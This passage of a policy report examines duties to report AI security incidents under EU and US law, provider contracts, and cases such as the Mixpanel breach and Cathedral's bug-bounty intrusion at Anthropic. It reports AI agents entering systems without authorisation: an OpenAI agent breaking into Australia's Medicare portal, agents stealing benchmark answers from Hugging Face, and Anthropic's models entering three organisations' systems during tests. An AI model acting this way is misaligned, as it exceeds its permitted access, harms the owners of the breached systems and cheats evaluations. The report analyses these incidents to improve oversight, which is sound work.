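The timing of the Hugging Face break-in may also help the companies. It happened in July, when the reporting duty was in force but the power to fine was not. That timing would not protect them from fines for later incidents or for failing to answer the Commission's questions properly.

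### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

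No AI law in the EU, California or New York would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under the Code, providers report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the Act. In California, they report to a state emergency office. New York's law, had it been in force, would have let the office receiving a report share it with other government bodies at its discretion. The EU can share such reports with countries outside the bloc, but only under confidentiality agreements.

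Whether a reporting deadline would have helped also depends on when OpenAI learned what its agent had done. If it knew in June, a five-day limit would have brought a report to the AI Office within about a week, about two months before Australia was told. If it found out only in September, a deadline that starts with awareness would have made no difference. A duty to search past tests, as Anthropic did in July and August, might have revealed the break-in sooner. A rule requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their model enters might have done the same, and would also have let Medicare's staff preserve their logs while these still covered June.

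### Whether the duties should be wider

According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in under the state laws. Three of the four parts of the definition require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. The fourth requires deception of the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, and a materially higher catastrophic risk. They consider the increase in risk the hardest condition to meet. It could be argued that the break-in met this condition, because the statutes list a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could occur, and the agents carried one out. But getting from stolen benchmark answers to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage still takes a long chain of reasoning.

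They object more broadly that a developer often can't know whether an incident meets such conditions until someone has investigated it, and the report is meant to prompt that investigation. They propose requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, and of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards. They also want more information about models that developers use internally, because these are often more capable than public models and may have fewer safeguards.

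A wider rule on break-ins by AI agents would not have produced many reports so far, which weakens the usual argument that duties should be narrow to limit the burden on companies. Anthropic's search of its past tests found only four break-ins, and writing four short reports is a small burden for a company of that size. A rule covering every unauthorised read of model weights could produce many more reports, because an engineer with the wrong permissions might trigger it. Limiting that rule to reads by outsiders, or reads that the developer can't explain within a few days, would remove most of the trivial cases.

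Reporting quickly during an intrusion takes time away from removing the intruder, because the same people do both. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full account after the company has resolved the incident. The Code already comes close to this by accepting incomplete first reports. An office that collects accounts of how intruders reached model weights also becomes a target, and Arnold and Llerena accept that wider reporting duties need clear confidentiality rules.

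A wide duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that didn't search its records the way Anthropic did would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Starting the deadline when a company knew or should have known about an incident would add some pressure to look, though regulators would have to argue about what a careful company would have noticed.

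Congress is considering wider reporting triggers. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have required providers to report unauthorised access to model weights even if no harm resulted, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists it as one of three major proposals before Congress in early December, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

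There is a strong case for requiring developers to report stolen weights even if no one has been injured, because the theft can't be undone and the developer may never see the harm. The case for extending AI laws to platforms like Fireworks AI is weaker. Their customers lost keys, files and personal data, which could happen at any hosting company, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure how many customers' secrets a company holds.

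## Breach law, contracts and notice to customers

No AI law appears to have required anyone to report the October breaches at Fireworks AI, but general breach law still required Uber to notify nearly 150,000 drivers. Privacy law requires each company that held the data to notify the next one. The supplier tells the AI provider, which tells the enterprise customer, which tells the people in the records. Cybersecurity and securities laws also require reports to governments and investors, often within days.

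### Who must tell whom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, separates controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it for them. When a company sends its customers' messages to an AI model, the company is usually the controller and the AI provider its processor. After a breach, their duties are:

1. The processor tells the controller "without undue delay" after learning of the breach, however small the risk.
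2. The controller reports to its national privacy regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
3. If the risk to people is high, the controller also tells them without undue delay.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, considers a controller aware of a breach once its processor reports it. If a supplier takes three days to tell the AI provider, and the provider takes three more to tell the enterprise customer, the customer then has 72 hours to notify the regulator. The customer is the only one of the three with a fixed deadline, and it can meet that deadline even if the regulator learns of the breach nine days after the supplier discovered it.

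When Notion's assistant answers a law firm's question, the firm is normally the controller, Notion its processor and Fireworks AI a subprocessor. If a European firm's conversations were among the stolen transcripts, its 72-hour notification period began when Notion contacted the firm, a week after Fireworks AI first contacted Notion.

An AI provider is usually the controller of its own account and billing records. If an intruder takes billing records and prompts, the provider reports the theft of the billing records itself and tells its customers about the prompts. Each customer then decides whether to report, so one intrusion can lead to hundreds of reports. South Korea's privacy regulator received 1,019 breach reports from January to October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025. An official attributed part of the increase to attacks on suppliers and processors, according to HeadTopics'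 *AI 해킹 확산에 개인정보 유출 신고 1,019건…작년 두 배 넘어* (2026).

US state laws similarly divide the duty between the data's owner and the vendor holding it. In California, a vendor must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, the owner has had 30 days from discovering or being told of the breach to notify residents, with extra time if it needs to establish the scope. Uber dated its notice 28 days after it confirmed the access and 32 days after Fireworks AI first told it of the breach, so it needed extra time only if the 30 days began on the earlier date.

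State laws also cover less data than the GDPR. California's law covers a name combined with an identifier such as a driver's licence number, or a login with its password. Names and work email addresses alone don't qualify, and a chat transcript qualifies only if it contains a type of data the law lists. Under the GDPR, all of these are personal data.

The EU may soon loosen its breach-reporting rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that controllers report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do so, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, kept both changes in the position it adopted on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU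 data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

The Commission's proposal leaves the processor's duty unchanged, according to Conventus Law. An AI provider would still have to tell its customers about a leak of business contacts, but few of those customers would have to tell a regulator. That would save a lot of paperwork, but regulators would lose the small reports that can show that many companies' leaks came from the same supplier.

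### Cybersecurity and securities rules

| Rule | Who reports | Deadlines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month after that | Applies through national laws |
| DORA, the EU's rules for the financial sector | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it; update 72 hours later; final report a month after the update | In force since January 2025 |
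| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting duty since 11 September 2026 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after judging an incident material | In force |
| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure law | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, by the government's estimate | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Awaiting a final rule |

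NIS2 is likely to cover an AI provider whose platform counts as a cloud computing service. A 2024 Commission regulation specifies which incidents such a provider must report, including intrusions that could lead to the theft of its own trade secrets and suspected attacks that compromise the confidentiality or integrity of customers' data. An attack on one customer's data can be enough to require a report. The directive (text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2025) lets member states exempt certain organisations working in areas such as national security, defence and law enforcement.

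The financial-sector rules require the bank to report an incident, even when the break-in happened at its AI provider. The bank may have only hours to file a report that depends on facts only the provider has. DORA therefore requires the bank's contract to oblige the provider to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. Other customers could ask for the same clause.

The Cyber Resilience Act fits a tampered release most closely. It requires makers to report severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code on users' systems, and to inform affected users. LiteLLM's altered version 1.107.0 appeared on 21 October, less than six weeks after the reporting duty began. If LiteLLM knew of the altered version when PyPI stopped offering it at 13:23 UTC, its early warning under the Act was due by 13:23 UTC the next day.

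But the Act doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The altered release was the free version and never appeared in LiteLLM's private registry for paying customers, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. A regulator could answer that LiteLLM sells an Enterprise edition of the same program.

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that the SEC's four-day disclosure rule still applies to listed companies. The four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and it must decide without unreasonable delay. The rule also covers incidents on systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a listed enterprise customer may have to disclose a break-in at its AI provider, even if the provider isn't listed.

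CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a final rule from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the rule for White House review on 1 October. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

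The draft covers information technology companies above a size limit, which would probably include the large AI providers. Serious compromises through a third party can count as reportable incidents. Companies would also have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US*. This requirement may matter more to investigators than the 72-hour deadline, because many AI providers delete logs after about 30 days.

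One incident can fall under several of these rules. Companies may have to report the same event to different authorities in several member states, according to the Commission's presentation in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2025). The Commission proposed a single EU reporting portal, but several governments objected that it would be complex and could itself become a security risk, according to Agence Europe. The Council now wants one portal in each member state.

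### Stolen weights, stolen prompts and a tampered model

| Event at an AI provider | Privacy law | Cybersecurity law | SEC rule, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a base model's weights | Usually no report | NIS2 report, if the provider is covered and the weights are its trade secret | Report if material |
| Theft of customers' prompts | Provider tells customers; they report if people are at risk | NIS2 report, if the provider is covered | Report if material, possibly by customers too |
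| Tampering with a hosted model | Report if personal data leaks or is altered as a result | NIS2 report, if the provider is covered and the tampering compromises customers' data or seriously disrupts the service | Report if material |

For stolen weights, NIS2 is stricter than the AI laws. California's SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, and the EU's Code of Practice allows five days. A cloud company covered by NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of an intrusion that could expose its trade secrets, even without evidence of harm. The trade-secret test doesn't apply if the weights have already been published.

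Theft of a customer's fine-tuned weights may also be a personal data breach. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must assess how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Researchers have recovered training records from fine-tuned models, so a hospital that loses an adapter trained on patients' files should assume that the GDPR applies until tests show otherwise.

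Tampering with a model is hard to classify because the alteration itself may not affect any personal data. If the altered model sends prompts to an attacker, that is a breach. If it only gives bad answers, privacy law probably doesn't apply, unless a customer's program writes those answers into people's records.

### What providers promise in their contracts

The GDPR requires a contract between controller and processor, and most AI customers accept the provider's standard terms. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft run AI models for other companies. Their 2025 standard data-processing terms differ mainly in what a breach notice to customers has to contain.

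| Provider | When it tells the customer | What the notice contains | Help with the customer's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Without undue delay after becoming aware | What AWS is able to disclose, subject to confidentiality | Through the information in the notice |
| Google Cloud | Promptly and without undue delay | Nature of the incident, affected resources, steps taken and recommended, a contact; the rest as it becomes known | Does not examine customers' data to work out which laws apply |
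| Microsoft | Promptly and without undue delay | Detailed information about the incident | Reasonable efforts to help with the report to the regulator |

None of the three providers promises notice within a set number of hours. Google Cloud's terms are the most useful to an investigator, because they commit the company to naming the affected resources and sending updates. Customers have to negotiate separately for copies of access logs or for the provider to stop deleting them.

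These promises also cover less than a customer might expect. AWS defines a security incident as a breach of its own security that affects customer data. If a thief steals a Bedrock key from a hosting platform such as Railway, AWS's security has not failed, so the promise doesn't apply. Anthropic's data-processing agreement for schools makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, which could include activity by a thief.

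In these contracts, "customer data" generally means what customers put into the service, so names and email addresses in the provider's sales or analytics systems may fall outside the clause. The breaches at Mixpanel and Anthropic both involved such records.

### Mixpanel and the 16-day wait

In November 2025, attackers used a deceptive text message to break into the analytics company Mixpanel. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) dates the discovery to 8 November, while OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November. Mixpanel soon told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the stolen dataset until 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

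Mixpanel took 16 days to give OpenAI the affected dataset, and OpenAI went public one day later. The dataset included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, so a thief could have used those 16 days to send convincing phishing emails to people who had received no warning. OpenAI probably couldn't have compiled a complete list of victims without the file, but it could have issued a general warning as soon as Mixpanel contacted it.

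Under the GDPR, OpenAI was probably the controller of this data and Mixpanel its processor. Regulators consider a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably sure that someone has compromised personal data. Whether the 72 hours began with Mixpanel's first message or with the dataset therefore depends on how sure the first message made OpenAI. The GDPR also allowed OpenAI to report early and add details later.

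OpenAI's public notice also wrongly described the victims as only API users, and ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* repeated the assurance that ordinary ChatGPT users were unaffected. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified all of them at the same time as the API users.

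The list of recipients was therefore correct, but the public description was wrong for 23 days. A ChatGPT user who checked the email against the public notice could reasonably have mistaken it for the kind of phishing attempt the notice warned about.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. It tested Anthropic's systems under a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff failed to break in after a few days of trying, but its AI agents then did so within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. Инк reports that Cathedral told Anthropic and the software makers in early October. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October.

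| Question | Anthropic's account | Cathedral's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach? | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models |
| Who noticed first? | Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report | Cathedral reported its findings through the programme |
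| Did Cathedral follow the rules? | No, it did not disclose all its activity | It kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice |
| How serious was it? | Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications | Flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations |

Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' prompts, Claude's answers, source code or model weights. The company cut off the access the same day and took the affected services offline until the software makers confirmed their fixes.

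Both companies had reasons to influence how the story was told. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) notes that Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus the day the story appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic was not yet listed, so the SEC's four-day disclosure rule did not apply. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post, called them significant and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

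The dispute over disclosure affects the scope. If Cathedral left out some of its activity, its report shows only the minimum extent of the incident, and Anthropic has to reconstruct the rest from its own logs and those of the software makers. Anthropic's statement that it saw no sign of anyone else using the flaws depends on the same logs. The assurance about prompts doesn't settle whether customer information was exposed, since a meeting transcript or Slack message could contain a customer's plans even if its prompts were safe.

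According to 김, in *앤스로픽 클로드, 국내 기업 계정 100여개 정보 유출*, South Korea's privacy regulator said on 9 November that Anthropic had reported the exposure of about 100 Korean business accounts on 31 October. The regulator was still conducting a preliminary review and had not opened a formal investigation. It said cases involving foreign companies can take longer because it may have to request documents first.

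Anthropic's notices to customers listed account and organisation numbers, names and email addresses as possibly exposed. On 8 November Lydia Hallie, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Cathedral had accessed account information including names, email addresses and subscription plans, but not prompts, outputs or payment details. The figure of 100 is for accounts, so the number of people affected is probably higher.

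Korean law normally allows 72 hours to report a leak caused by an outside intrusion. Anthropic reported more than three weeks after Cathedral did and five days after the Post's story. That looks late, but the deadline depends on when Anthropic learned that Korean customers' data was involved, and the regulator has not given that date. To learn this, Anthropic would have had to match the records Cathedral opened to customers in each country, and an incomplete report from Cathedral would have slowed that work.

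Anthropic moved faster in July, after finding that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. It sent notices on 27 July, three days after the discovery. It had transcripts of everything the models had done and only three organisations to contact.

### Fast notice and accurate notice

A provider that waits for certainty avoids false alarms and corrections. Fireworks AI initially told Notion that the stolen data looked synthetic, and Notion then deleted its files from Fireworks, possibly along with useful evidence. Early notices also create work for customers, who may have to consult lawyers and start their own investigations. If most warnings prove unnecessary, customers may ignore them.

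How much these costs matter depends on what the intruder could have taken. The invented provider of earlier sections had 400 customers with exposed secrets, and its best estimate on 8 April was that the intruder had opened the secrets of 60. If that estimate is right, warning all 400 would give 340 of them unnecessary work, which would cost $170,000 at five hours each and $100 an hour. The two stolen keys that Wiz traced cost their victims about $50,000 each, so a warning that prevents the misuse of four keys would pay for itself. Customers can't replace exposed email addresses as they can keys, so taking a few more days to find out whose addresses leaked would do less harm.

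Most of the laws resolve this conflict through staged reporting. The GDPR lets a controller provide information in phases, NIS2 requires a brief warning first, and the SEC requires companies to amend their filings when missing facts become available. Contracts between providers and customers are less consistent. Of the three sets of terms compared above, only Google Cloud's explicitly promise an initial notice with whatever is known, followed by further details.

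The law is also vague about customers whose data was exposed but not recorded as accessed. The invented provider, which is missing four days of logs, could argue that it is not yet "aware" of a breach affecting them. A contract can settle this by requiring notice of reasonably suspected access as well as confirmed access. The provider should word the two kinds of notice differently, because customers with confirmed access have more to investigate.

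A notice is most useful when it is specific to the customer. The table shows what the invented provider could send on 5 April to a customer with no recorded read.

| Part of the notice | Example | What the customer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Item at risk | The key named "claims-archive", stored since 12 February | Cancel that key with the company that issued it |
| Status | Exposed; no recorded read, but no logs for 1 to 4 March | Judge how thoroughly to search |
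| Period | 1 to 10 March, in UTC | Search the right dates, and keep searching after them for use of the key |
| Traces of the intruder | Network addresses and session names | Separate the intruder from the provider's normal traffic |
| Personal data | None known in the provider's store; the archive behind the key may hold some | Decide whether the 72-hour duty applies |
| Evidence | Storage logs saved from 5 March onwards | Request its own entries |
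| Next update | 8 April, even if nothing has changed | Plan without waiting for news |

The advice in a notice should match the data that was exposed. OpenAI told the people affected by the Mixpanel breach to watch for phishing but not to replace their keys, because the attackers had not taken any. SC Media's *Data exposure confirmed by Anthropic* reports that when a contractor for Anthropic mistakenly sent an outsider a file of customers' names and outstanding balances, the company warned customers about suspicious payment requests.

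A notice may also go unread. AWS sends its notices to the account's administrators and makes the customer responsible for keeping their contact details up to date, so a notice may go to an employee who left years ago. A customer can avoid this by registering a shared security address with every provider. The provider can post the same facts on its website or in the customer's account console so that recipients can check that the email is real.
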